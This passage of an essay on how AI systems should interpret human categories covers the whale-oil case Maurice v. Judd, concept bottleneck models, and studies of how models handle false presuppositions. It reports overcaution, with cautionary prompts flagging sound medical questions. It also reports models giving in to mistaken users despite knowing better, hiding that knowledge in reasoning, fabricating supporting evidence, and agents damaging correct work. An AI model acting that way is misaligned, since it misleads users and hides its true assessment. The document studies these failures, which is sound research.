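In 1818 a New York court had to choose between two meanings of "fish" (Historical Society of the New York Courts, *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*). To protect buyers from contaminated oil, state law required the inspection of all fish oil and set a $25 penalty for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. When an inspector, James Maurice, sued for the penalty, Judd replied that whale oil wasn't fish oil.

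Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly used "fish oil" to include whale oil, and quoted scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the legislature then passed a law that limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge refused Judd's request, taking the new law as a sign that the old one had covered whale oil.

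The scoring rule shows what would make a merchant right or wrong to call whales fish. Suppose an interpreter has heard the merchant call whales fish three times, and people use a word according to its meaning 95 per cent of the time. Each remark is then 19 times as likely under the folk meaning of "fish", which includes whales, as under the biological meaning, which doesn't. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so three remarks put the folk meaning 8.8 points ahead on fit.

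In an everyday vocabulary, the folk meaning is a basic term, and the biological meaning is "fish and not mammal", with two connectives. In a zoologist's vocabulary, the biological meaning is basic, and the folk meaning is "fish or whale", with one. If we set the folk meaning's fit at zero, the scores are:

| Base vocabulary | λ | Folk meaning | Biological meaning | Is the merchant wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
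| Everyday | 1 | 0 | −10.8 | No |
| Everyday | 10 | 0 | −28.8 | No |
| Zoologist's | 1 | −1 | −8.8 | No |
| Zoologist's | 10 | −10 | −8.8 | Yes |

With the everyday vocabulary, the merchant is right whatever the weight on length, λ. With the zoologist's vocabulary, the merchant is wrong only if λ is above 8.8. That is a very heavy weight, since at a λ of 10 each extra connective makes a meaning about 22,000 times less probable before any evidence. The result can also change when the merchant repeats the mistake, which should not make it correct. If the merchant calls a whale a fish a fourth time, the folk meaning's lead on fit grows to 11.8 points and the merchant is right again.

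The zoologist's category is also less natural than it looks. Biologists now prefer groups that form a whole branch of the evolutionary tree, an ancestor and all its descendants, and fish are not such a group. A salmon is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, so any branch that contains both salmon and sharks also contains cows, whales and people. If the basic terms named whole branches, "vertebrate" might be one of them, while "fish" would need a longer definition that excluded land vertebrates and their descendants. An interpreter that gave enough weight to this kind of naturalness might therefore take "fish" to mean vertebrates. Whales and people would then both be fish, which would make Mitchill's remark true in a way he can't have intended.

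The right meaning of a category depends on what the category is for. Rules about trade and tax usually need the traders' category, because people have to know in advance what they owe. In *United States v. Burdett* (1836), Justice Story had to decide whether some whale oil was the product of "foreign fishing" under the revenue laws. The dispute was over whether the fishing was foreign, which Story said depended on the ship and its voyage when the crew caught the whales. A system that applies such a rule has no reason to tell a merchant that whale oil isn't a product of fishing.

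An allergy warning should use the category that predicts the reaction. Suppose a diner who is allergic to fish thinks eels are snakes and asks a restaurant's system for dishes without fish. If the system follows the diner's category, it may recommend eel, which can cause the same reaction as other fish. The system should use the biological category and explain that it left out eel because eels are fish.

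A system can sometimes correct a mistake about biology without settling what the user means by "fish". If a pupil asks how fish such as whales breathe underwater, the question contains a mistake whether or not "fish" includes whales, because whales hold their breath underwater.

### Charity and humanity

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson defended the *principle of charity*, the idea that we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards. He argued that we can make sense of someone's mistakes only if we agree with them about much else. For example, someone who says that whales have roots and leaves is probably not talking about whales.

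Charity allows for some error, but it can lead to the wrong interpretation when a mistake is easy to explain. In Richard Grandy's 1973 example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. Paul's remark would be true if it were about the man in the garden, but Paul doesn't know that man is there.

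Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which we interpret people as having the beliefs and desires we would probably have in their position. Anyone could have mistaken the water for a martini, so Paul was talking about the man in front of him and was wrong.

Designers can include this idea in the calculation of fit. The earlier scores assumed that a merchant who used "fish" in the biological sense would call a whale a fish only 5 per cent of the time. That is reasonable for someone who knows that whales are mammals, but a merchant who doesn't know will call them fish on either meaning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that this merchant doesn't know:

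P(three remarks | biological meaning) = 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.69
P(three remarks | folk meaning) = 0.95³ ≈ 0.86

The three remarks now favour the folk meaning by only 1.25 to 1. Further repetition can't increase this ratio, because the same ignorance would explain every remark. The merchant therefore can't make a mistake correct by repeating it. But usage now provides so little evidence that the prior determines the result. At a λ of 1, the merchant is wrong under the zoologist's vocabulary and right under the everyday one.

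The interpreter can get better evidence of what the merchant meant by offering a correction, such as that whales breathe air and suckle their young. A merchant who replies "then they aren't fish" probably meant "fish" in the biological sense and was mistaken. One who replies that whales are still fish for the purposes of the oil trade was probably using the folk meaning. This applies Chalmers's point that a word's reference depends on the judgements speakers make once they know the facts.

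### When people accept two meanings at once

The merchant might also say that whales are fish in one sense and not in another. Many people respond this way to a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. In it, a liquid on a distant planet called Twin Earth looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but is made of a compound other than H2O. Philosophers have usually said that the liquid isn't water.

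In *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), Tobia, Newman and Knobe put this case and similar ones about gold and tigers to 600 people, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. For water, 54 per cent chose the statement that the liquid is water in one sense but not truly water in another, 25 per cent said it simply wasn't water, and 21 per cent said it simply was. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold and tigers, at 68 and 42 per cent. But when the liquid didn't look like water and wasn't drinkable, 81 per cent said it simply wasn't water.

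Context affected which sense people used. Tobia and colleagues told another group about a rule that used the word. In one version, a university had to give students water for a science test, and in another, a town banned people from filling home pools with water without approval. Across the water, gold and tiger cases, people were more willing to count the imitation as the real thing under the town's rule. They responded similarly to a genetically modified fish that looked and tasted like salmon. Both online participants and graduate students at leading universities were more willing to call it salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. The jurors in Maurice v. Judd may have reasoned the same way, accepting what Mitchill said about whales without thinking it settled what the law meant.

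People might instead give two-sense answers to describe a borderline case, as they might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a sense. When Tobia and colleagues asked about each sense separately, average agreement was only a little above the midpoint, at 4.7 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale. But other evidence also suggests that chemical composition isn't all that matters. Tobia and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Barbara Malt, whose participants estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, although people call salt water "water" and don't usually call tea that. *Water is not H2O* questions the general assumption that ordinary words for kinds match scientific categories.

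If many words work like this, an interpreter that always picks one meaning will sometimes correct people who aren't mistaken. They may know the scientific category and be using the word in its everyday sense.

### Questions with false presuppositions

Most tests of how AI systems respond to users' mistakes involve factual errors rather than unusual categories. Many use questions with false *presuppositions*, which are untrue claims that the question takes for granted. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 585 expert-checked questions about cancer that contain false presuppositions. No model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected the false presupposition in more than 43 per cent of the questions.

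Cautionary instructions raised the rate to 80 per cent, but they also led the system to report false presuppositions in 41 per cent of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed contained none. Its scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

These false alarms are a serious problem if most questions are sound. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions from patients contain a false presupposition. A system with these error rates would correct 40 of them but also object to about 390 of the 950 sound questions, so only about one objection in eleven would be right. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that presupposition checks made answers to ordinary questions worse because the fact-checking step too often rejected claims it couldn't prove. Designers therefore have a practical reason to give users some benefit of the doubt, since a user whose claim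 the system can't verify is usually right.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning before answering helps models challenge false claims. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Models from 2025 failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims even when they reasoned first, and 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest level. Without reasoning, their overall accuracy was only slightly lower.

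Some of these failures may be correct interpretations of the request, since a person who demands an article supporting a claim may be preparing for a debate. But that doesn't excuse fabricated evidence, which Sathyanathan and colleagues found in about 12 per cent of the 240 failures they read, almost always at the two most insistent levels.

How a question introduces a falsehood also affects whether a model answers correctly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 falsehoods, each worded in five ways. The model gave wrong answers to 18 of the 25 questions that presupposed the falsehood, but to only 11 of the other 100 prompts.

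These tests don't show that the models misunderstood the questions. A model that accepts a false presupposition may lack the relevant fact or may not have checked the presupposition, or its training may have discouraged it from objecting. Researchers have to test the same claim in more than one setting to find out which explanation is correct.

### Knowing the fact and not saying it

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims. One was that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it mainly for his work on light. When the researchers presented the claims alone, the models corrected 80 to 99 per cent of them. When they put the same claims into routine tasks, such as writing a summary, with instructions that discouraged unrequested comments, the models corrected only 10 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell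 from 96 to 10 per cent.

The models had mostly shown knowledge of the facts, so gaps in knowledge don't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues also examined one model's word probabilities and found that the false words were about equally unlikely in both settings. This is weaker evidence, because a model can give a sentence a low probability even when it is true. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number of tries before a model complied was between one and four, so the failure rate for a single request may be lower. The models were also partly following their instructions, which discouraged comments.

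Restoring the corrections was difficult. In 134 cases where the model Qwen3.5-9B had not made a correction, an explicit instruction to check facts produced one in only 20 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal state raised this to 58 per cent, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 78 to 61. A different adjustment avoided this loss but produced corrections in only 33 per cent of cases.

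Models may also abandon a correct answer when a user keeps disagreeing. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confident but mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. They tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 false presuppositions. The models failed on 25 to 51 per cent of them within five turns, and on 65 to 97 per cent within 25 turns. They failed to state the correct position at the start in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

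In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, the model had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed cases where the model gave in.

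Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the highest figures probably exaggerate the everyday risk. The recent models tested in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also made almost no errors on simple tests with false premises or brief pushback, though the samples were small. But Tang and colleagues counted a later reply as a collapse only if the model asserted the false claim outright, so their figures leave out many smaller concessions. Users may also not notice the problem. In the experiments in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people trusted agreeable models more and became more certain of their own opinions.

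Both experiments mainly measure willingness to disagree. To test interpretation, researchers would need a word with two plausible meanings and a way to tell which one the model used. For example, they could ask for "a list of Atlantic fish that have to come up for air". A model that includes whales has recognised the folk meaning of "fish", and if it adds that whales are mammals, it has also corrected the user. Scoring these separately would show whether a model that fails to correct the user has misunderstood the request or just left out the correction.

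### Interpreting first and correcting afterwards

Defenders of built-in human concepts can reply that interpreting and answering are separate steps, just as the robot with the ball could use its user's physics to infer the goal and its own physics to act. If a merchant asks which fish oils need inspection, a system can answer that the whale oil does, even though whales are mammals. Findings by Tang and colleagues lend this reply some support. They found that a model can keep a correct belief while discussing a user's false one, but also that the correction may never reach the user.

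This approach works best in conversation, where one reply can use the user's category and correct it. The system can save corrections for mistakes that would affect what the user believes or does next, since commenting on every unusual category would irritate people and produce many false alarms. A pupil who thinks that whales have gills needs a correction, while a merchant who knows the inspection rules probably doesn't.

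The two steps also have to learn from different evidence. If a user keeps calling whales fish, the system should become more confident that the user's word covers whales, but it shouldn't change its own beliefs about whales. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* mentions work that describes sycophancy as moving further towards the user's beliefs than the evidence justifies. If the same network interprets requests and answers them, a change in how it does one may affect how it does the other.

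Separating the steps helps much less when the system has to act and can't comment. Suppose a manager tells a warehouse robot to move the fish oil to the inspection bay, and the robot finds a barrel of whale oil. A spoken answer could mention both meanings, but the robot must either move the barrel or leave it. It can still take account of its uncertainty by comparing costs. If leaving a barrel that needs inspection costs $25, as in 1818, and an unnecessary inspection costs $1, the robot should move the barrel if:

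25 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the instruction covers whale oil. The condition holds whenever p is above about 4 per cent, so the robot should move the barrel even if the manager probably meant only oil from true fish. The same reasoning favours leaving eel off the allergic diner's list.

Comparing the consequences of two errors is less useful when both are serious. On a customs form, listing the oil under either heading might lead to a large penalty, so the system should stop and ask. If it can't, it has to rely on its best guess of the meaning, and its conceptual prior may determine the outcome. The manager or customs officer may never learn that there were two meanings unless the system keeps a record for someone to read later.

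Giving in to a mistaken user can do more harm when a system acts as well as talks, because a false statement can be corrected later, but the system may already have overwritten a file or sent an order. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that AI agents damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake.

The reply also assumes that the system has both concepts. Suppose designers build a concept bottleneck for sorting oils, using labels from merchants who count whales as fish. Its concepts include "fish" but not "mammal". The system can follow the merchants' instructions perfectly, but it cannot represent that they are wrong about whales. To correct them, it would need a second vocabulary, or at least a side channel for the missing information.

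## Capability lost when human concepts are too crude

The oil-sorting system that lacks the concept "mammal" can't correct the merchants, but it can still sort the oil as they asked. In other tasks, a missing concept makes the system worse at the job itself. How much worse depends on how strictly the system must keep to human concepts and whether it can build new ones from them.

### The information limit

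Suppose a factory robot sorts tiles into four equally common grades, and its concept bottleneck contains only one concept, "cracked". The part of the system that chooses the grade receives no other information about the tile, so it can use at most two of the four grades and will be right at most half the time. A better camera or a larger network would not raise that limit.

A similar limit applies to any list of concepts. The best possible rule picks the likeliest outcome for each combination of concepts, so:

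highest possible accuracy = Σ_c max_y P(c and y)

Here c runs over the combinations and y over the outcomes. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations. If N outcomes are equally likely, each combination contributes at most 1/N, and accuracy can't exceed 2ᵏ/N. Information theory has a more general version, called the data-processing inequality:

information(outcome; decision) ≤ information(outcome; concepts)

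Both sides are measured in bits. Four equally likely grades have two bits of uncertainty, and one yes-or-no concept can remove at most one bit.

A long list of concepts doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the concepts also have to be relevant to the task. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough in principle to separate 200 species of bird, but eight concepts about the weather in the photograph would be nearly useless.

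In practice, bottlenecks sometimes avoid the limit by accident. Many pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the network can learn to encode other information in the decimals. For example, it might output 0.91 for "cracked" when a cracked tile is thick and 0.92 when it is thin. This leakage raises accuracy, but the number no longer reflects only whether the tile is cracked. Designers can prevent leakage by rounding every estimate to yes or no, but then the limit applies in full.

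The inequality also applies to systems that nobody designed as bottlenecks. *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) argues that some models lose spatial detail when training pushes their representations of images towards text too early, and that later reasoning cannot recover it.

### What the first bottlenecks lost

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured how much capability was lost on two tasks. In one, a network had to identify 200 species from 11,788 photographs of birds, using only 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the other, it graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using only ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The researchers trained these networks in three ways and compared them with two networks that were not restricted to the human concepts.

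| Model | Bird species wrong | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, two parts trained independently | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, second part trained on the first part's estimates | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted, concepts ignored | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Unrestricted, concepts learned as an extra task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The network in the last row also learned the human attributes but could use anything else in the image, and it made the fewest mistakes. So learning the concepts helped with birds, and the loss came from restricting the network to them. Training both parts together recovered most of the loss, because it let the network adjust its version of each concept to suit the task.

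On x-rays, the network with the bottleneck did slightly better than the standard network and needed far fewer training examples to reach the same accuracy. But radiologists use these same clinical concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain nearly everything needed to predict it. The test could not have revealed anything in the image that those concepts leave out.

Other research on the same collection of x-rays suggests that radiologists' grades leave something out. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade. Black patients had more pain than the standard grades could explain. The grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43 per cent. The x-rays therefore contained visible signs of the causes of pain that the grading scale, which dates from 1957,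 did not capture. A concept bottleneck built on that scale could have matched the radiologists perfectly and still missed those signs.

### Side channels

Designers can recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, which lets the decision depend on more than the listed concepts:

decision = f(concepts, side channel)

The side channel might be a few hundred numbers that the network computes from the image. Nobody has assigned them a meaning, so a supervisor who reads the concepts no longer sees everything the decision depends on. In the worst case, the system doesn't use the concepts at all.

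Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure how far this has gone. They run the system twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of inputs on which the two runs agree:

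SIS = P(normal decision = decision without the side channel)

If a robot's choice of bin changes for 400 tiles out of 1,000, its score is 60 per cent. The paper's statistical bound puts the true figure within about 4 percentage points of this, with 95 per cent confidence. The paper's worked example gives 2 points, which seems to be a slip. Designers can also use the measure in training, by penalising the system whenever its two runs disagree and choosing how heavy the penalty is.

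A side channel can do more than supply missing information. Suppose the robot must reject any tile that is green or cracked but not both. This is the "exclusive or" of the two concepts, and the concepts contain everything needed to decide. But suppose f is a simple weighted sum, which designers often prefer because people can read the weights. It adds w₁ if the tile is green and w₂ if it is cracked, and rejects the tile if the total is above a threshold t:

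green only: w₁ > t
cracked only: w₂ > t
neither: 0 ≤ t
both: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two lines imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights works, and the best rule of this kind gets one of the four kinds of tile wrong. If the side channel instead reports "green but not cracked" and "cracked but not green", adding the two is enough. An accuracy gap therefore doesn't prove that the list of concepts is too short, because the decision rule may be too simple to use the list.

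Debot and Marra tested both situations. In MNIST-Addition, a system sees two handwritten digits and gives their sum. Its concepts are the identities of the digits, which determine the sum. In CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the system uses attributes such as blond hair to decide whether someone is male, young or attractive, but these attributes don't fully determine the answer.

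Systems trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when adding digits, which some of them could have done without one. When trained with the penalty, systems that used a neural network for the decision learned to add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Most systems with simpler decision rules could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. One rule-based system achieved both after the researchers replaced some of its learned rules with rules from a decision tree.

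On CelebA, a system with a weighted-sum rule was 84.94 per cent accurate without the penalty and 84.75 per cent accurate with it. With the penalty, its largest weights moved from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair. The result is encouraging, but it compares the most accurate version of each kind, and the penalised version still had a side channel. It therefore doesn't show that a strict bottleneck would lose as little accuracy. Two of the labels, "young" and "attractive", also record how someone looked to a human annotator, so human concepts had an advantage, as they did with the x-rays.

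### When human similarities help a model, and when they hurt

Training on people's similarity judgements gives only a soft prior, so it might reduce capability less than a bottleneck does. The *Nature* paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues even reported gains, but earlier work by some of the same researchers shows that such training can also cause large losses.

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) first fitted a linear transformation to people's odd-one-out choices, as in the *Nature* paper, but with no penalty for changing anything else. One CLIP model, which had learned from captioned images, went from matching 47 per cent of people's choices to 60 per cent. But when it learned categories from five examples each, its average accuracy fell from 67.7 to 47.6 per cent.

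The fall happened because the judgements mostly reflect broad categories, since each person saw three randomly chosen objects, perhaps a dog, a lorry and an apple. A transformation fitted only to these judgements can remove the difference between a terrier and a spaniel without fitting them any worse. After the direct method, only 12 per cent of images kept the same nearest neighbour.

The team's alternative, called gLocal, adds a second term that preserves each image's neighbourhood. In simplified form, it minimises:

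(1 − α) × mismatch with people's choices + α × change in local similarities

With gLocal, the same CLIP model matched people almost as well as before (60.05 per cent instead of 60.13), and its accuracy on new categories rose to 69.9 per cent, so the earlier loss of accuracy had brought almost no improvement in the match.

Even with gLocal, two of the four image-and-caption models lost about half a point to a point of accuracy on the most fine-grained datasets, and models trained only to classify photographs gained little. The direct method did improve two of three models at spotting images that didn't belong to a given category, a task where broad groupings help.

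The kind of human judgement also matters. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes work by Sundaram and colleagues (2024), who trained models on human judgements about images with roughly the same content. People saw a reference image and two variations, which might differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects, and chose the variation more similar to the reference. The trained models did better than the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on dividing a scene into its parts. But they mostly got worse at classifying ordinary photographs, perhaps because images that look alike can belong to different categories.

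When the researchers trained on the odd-one-out choices instead, the models got worse at counting and at finding the same item of clothing in different photographs. So judgements about broad categories and judgements about appearance help with different tasks, and training on either can make a model worse at others. Training on judgements of appearance improved the clothing search most when it was brief, and the benefit began to shrink after about 1,000 steps.

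### A U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason why a halfway move towards human concepts might be worse than none. Suppose Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She describes it only through comparisons, such as whether it is more like a cat than a lorry. If Bob organises objects differently, some of her answers will be wrong by his lights. Let ε be the proportion that are. Each answer then carries at most this many bits of useful information:

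C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of comparisons Bob needs is proportional to 1/C. When ε is 10 per cent, he needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement, and at 40 per cent about 34 times as many. At 50 per cent he learns nothing from the answers. At 90 per cent he again needs only about 1.9 times as many, because he can reverse every answer. Performance should therefore be best when alignment is either very high or very low.

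In a study that compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements, moderately human-like models did worse than both the most and the least human-like ones. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models were 60 per cent accurate on photographs that usually fool such models, the five in the middle were 10 per cent accurate, and the five least human-like were 31 per cent accurate. Alignment explained about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned a category from one example.

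The theory may not be the right explanation for the good results at low alignment. Bob gains from reversing Alice's answers only if he disagrees with her more than half the time and knows it. A model can also score low on alignment and do well because of its architecture or training. The BEiT family of models had very low alignment and learned new categories well. The comparison is also between different models, so we can't infer from it what would happen to one model as designers gradually made it more human-like.

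Sucholutsky and Griffiths identify where human-like representations shouldn't be expected to help. The link between alignment with human representations and performance was weaker for pictures of clothes than for everyday objects, and weaker still for handwritten digits. For problems such as protein folding and drug design, they argue, a model should match the laws that govern the system rather than the way people see it. They give the analogy of a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. The alchemist knows the materials well but would learn little, because the alchemist has the wrong concepts for generalising from it.

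### Are more capable models less human-like?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that the better a network was at classifying and detecting objects, the better it predicted which images people would find similar. If human concepts held capable systems back, we might instead expect models to move away from them as they improved.

More recent models don't follow this pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tested vision transformers, the image version of the networks behind most language models. It used 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and checked whether the distortions that changed a model's representation most were also the ones people noticed most. Larger models matched people's judgments less closely, as did models trained on each image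 more times or with stronger versions of the standard methods for preventing overfitting. Greater variety in the training images made little difference.

All of these changes except variety usually make a model more accurate, so improving accuracy does seem to make a model less human-like. But the effect is on sensitivity to blur and noise, which has little to do with concepts such as "cracked" or "abusive". The experiment also doesn't show that making a model more human-like would make it less accurate, and gLocal is a counterexample to that claim.

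Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understand the features that vision models use internally. They showed people examples of what activates a feature, then asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. The features of the four newer general-purpose models were harder to understand than those of an older classifier of the same size.

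The researchers conclude that more capable models need not have less understandable features, because understandability did not correlate significantly with performance. That conclusion is too strong for a study of six models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.81, positive or negative, to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The correlations with accuracy at classifying images and at dividing scenes into parts ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable models tended to have less understandable features. On a third test, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero. The study also found that models whose broad categories resembled people's had more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset.

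### Concepts that machines found for themselves

Better evidence that human concepts can limit a system comes from board games, where a machine can play unlimited practice games and the rules determine the winner. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and its designers had given it human concepts, such as whether a group of stones could escape a "ladder", a common capturing sequence. David Silver and colleagues then introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It took only the stones on the board as input and began by playing random moves. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

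AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the score overstates the effect of leaving out human knowledge. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that human Go players use in the corners, and later played variations unknown to them more often. It learned ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. The human order of importance would have been the wrong one to build into this system.

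Its successor AlphaZero learned chess in the same way. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that its network had developed many familiar human concepts, such as material balance and king safety, without seeing a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it described AlphaZero's games better than it described those of top human players.

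Four leading grandmasters tried chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster had only about a dozen puzzles per round, so the smallest gain is about one puzzle, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The experiment still suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts were new to the best human players and could be learned by them.

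Defenders of built-in human concepts can point out that people set the goal for both programs. The designers defined winning by the human rules of Go and chess, and let the programs find their own ways to win. An interpreter could likewise use human concepts to work out what someone wants, and any concepts it likes to achieve it. This division suits games unusually well because their rules define success exactly. No such rules define success when a patient asks how bad their knee is, so a crude concept can distort the goal as well as the method.

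### The price of reasoning in human language

Language models raise a similar question when they write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes an early version that learned to reason through trial and error, with rewards mainly for correct answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. The company therefore added a reward for consistency:

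language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek reports that this slightly lowered performance, and that it kept the reward because people found the results easier to read. In a test described in the later version of the report, published in *Nature*, a smaller model showed no clear loss in mathematics and a slight loss in programming.

Keeping the model to one human vocabulary reduced its capability, but only slightly. This loss is weak evidence for concepts beyond human language, since the model was mixing languages that people already speak. Some ideas may have been shorter to write in Chinese and others in English.

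Mathematics provides stronger evidence that human vocabulary need not hold a system back. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People wrote Lean's basic rules and its definitions of numbers, functions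 and limits, and every new term in a Lean proof must have a definition that leads back to foundations like these. A system that includes AI can therefore solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years and still state every step in a vocabulary with human foundations.

The proof doesn't show that Claude used human concepts while searching for it. Lean restricts only what a system writes down, and the network's internal representations may be quite different. But for checking the result, the restriction on the output is what matters.

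### Why definitions make a vocabulary cheaper

Lean and a concept bottleneck both start from a list that people wrote, but the bottleneck loses more capability because its list only summarizes the input, and the later steps of the model can't use anything the summary omits. Lean's basic terms can describe a mathematical object in full, so a later definition can refer to any detail of it. Similarly, in chess, people can define every pattern that AlphaZero uses on the board if the basic terms are the pieces and squares, but they can't define most of those patterns if the basic terms are "material" and "king safety".

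Definitions also make it practical to express many ideas that would otherwise take too long to write out. They don't let a language express anything new in principle, since anyone can replace a defined term with its definition. But if each new term uses the previous one twice, then after 30 definitions, which fit on a page, writing out the last term in full would take more than a billion copies of the first.

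An interpreter that penalises long definitions benefits in the same way. A useful machine concept might need 50 connectives in the base vocabulary. With λ at 1, the scoring rule makes it about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable than a basic term before any evidence. Because the prior is soft, 73 independent observations that each favour the concept by 2 to 1 are enough to overcome it. If the system then names the concept and treats it as basic, which a bottleneck with a fixed list cannot do, the next instruction that involves it carries no penalty.

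People still have to understand the new terms, and naming a term doesn't explain it. A supervisor may not understand a definition with 50 logical connectives, even if it is exact.

### What no definition can reach

Some concepts can't be defined in a given vocabulary. In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove this. If two situations agree on everything the basic terms describe but differ in some other respect, no definition in those terms can capture the difference. The tile-sorting robot can't define "thin" using "green", "blue", "square" and "cracked", because any combination of those terms, however long, that applies to a tile also applies to a thinner one that is otherwise the same.

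Williams illustrates this limit of English with the imaginary Ectoplasmians. Much of what they talk about depends on properties that English can't define, even by combining its words. Lewis's original theory can handle them in principle, because it measures the length of a definition in terms of whatever properties are fundamental in the speakers' own world. A theory that starts from English can't, because English has no way to define their concepts.

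Williams replies that we could deny that the Ectoplasmians' words refer to anything in our sense of "refer". Their words would instead have something analogous to reference, based on a vocabulary that suits their world. This may be acceptable in philosophy, where the aim is to explain what our own word "refers" means. It doesn't help an engineer whose system has to act on an Ectoplasmian's instructions, because a system with a human base vocabulary would have no correct interpretation to choose.

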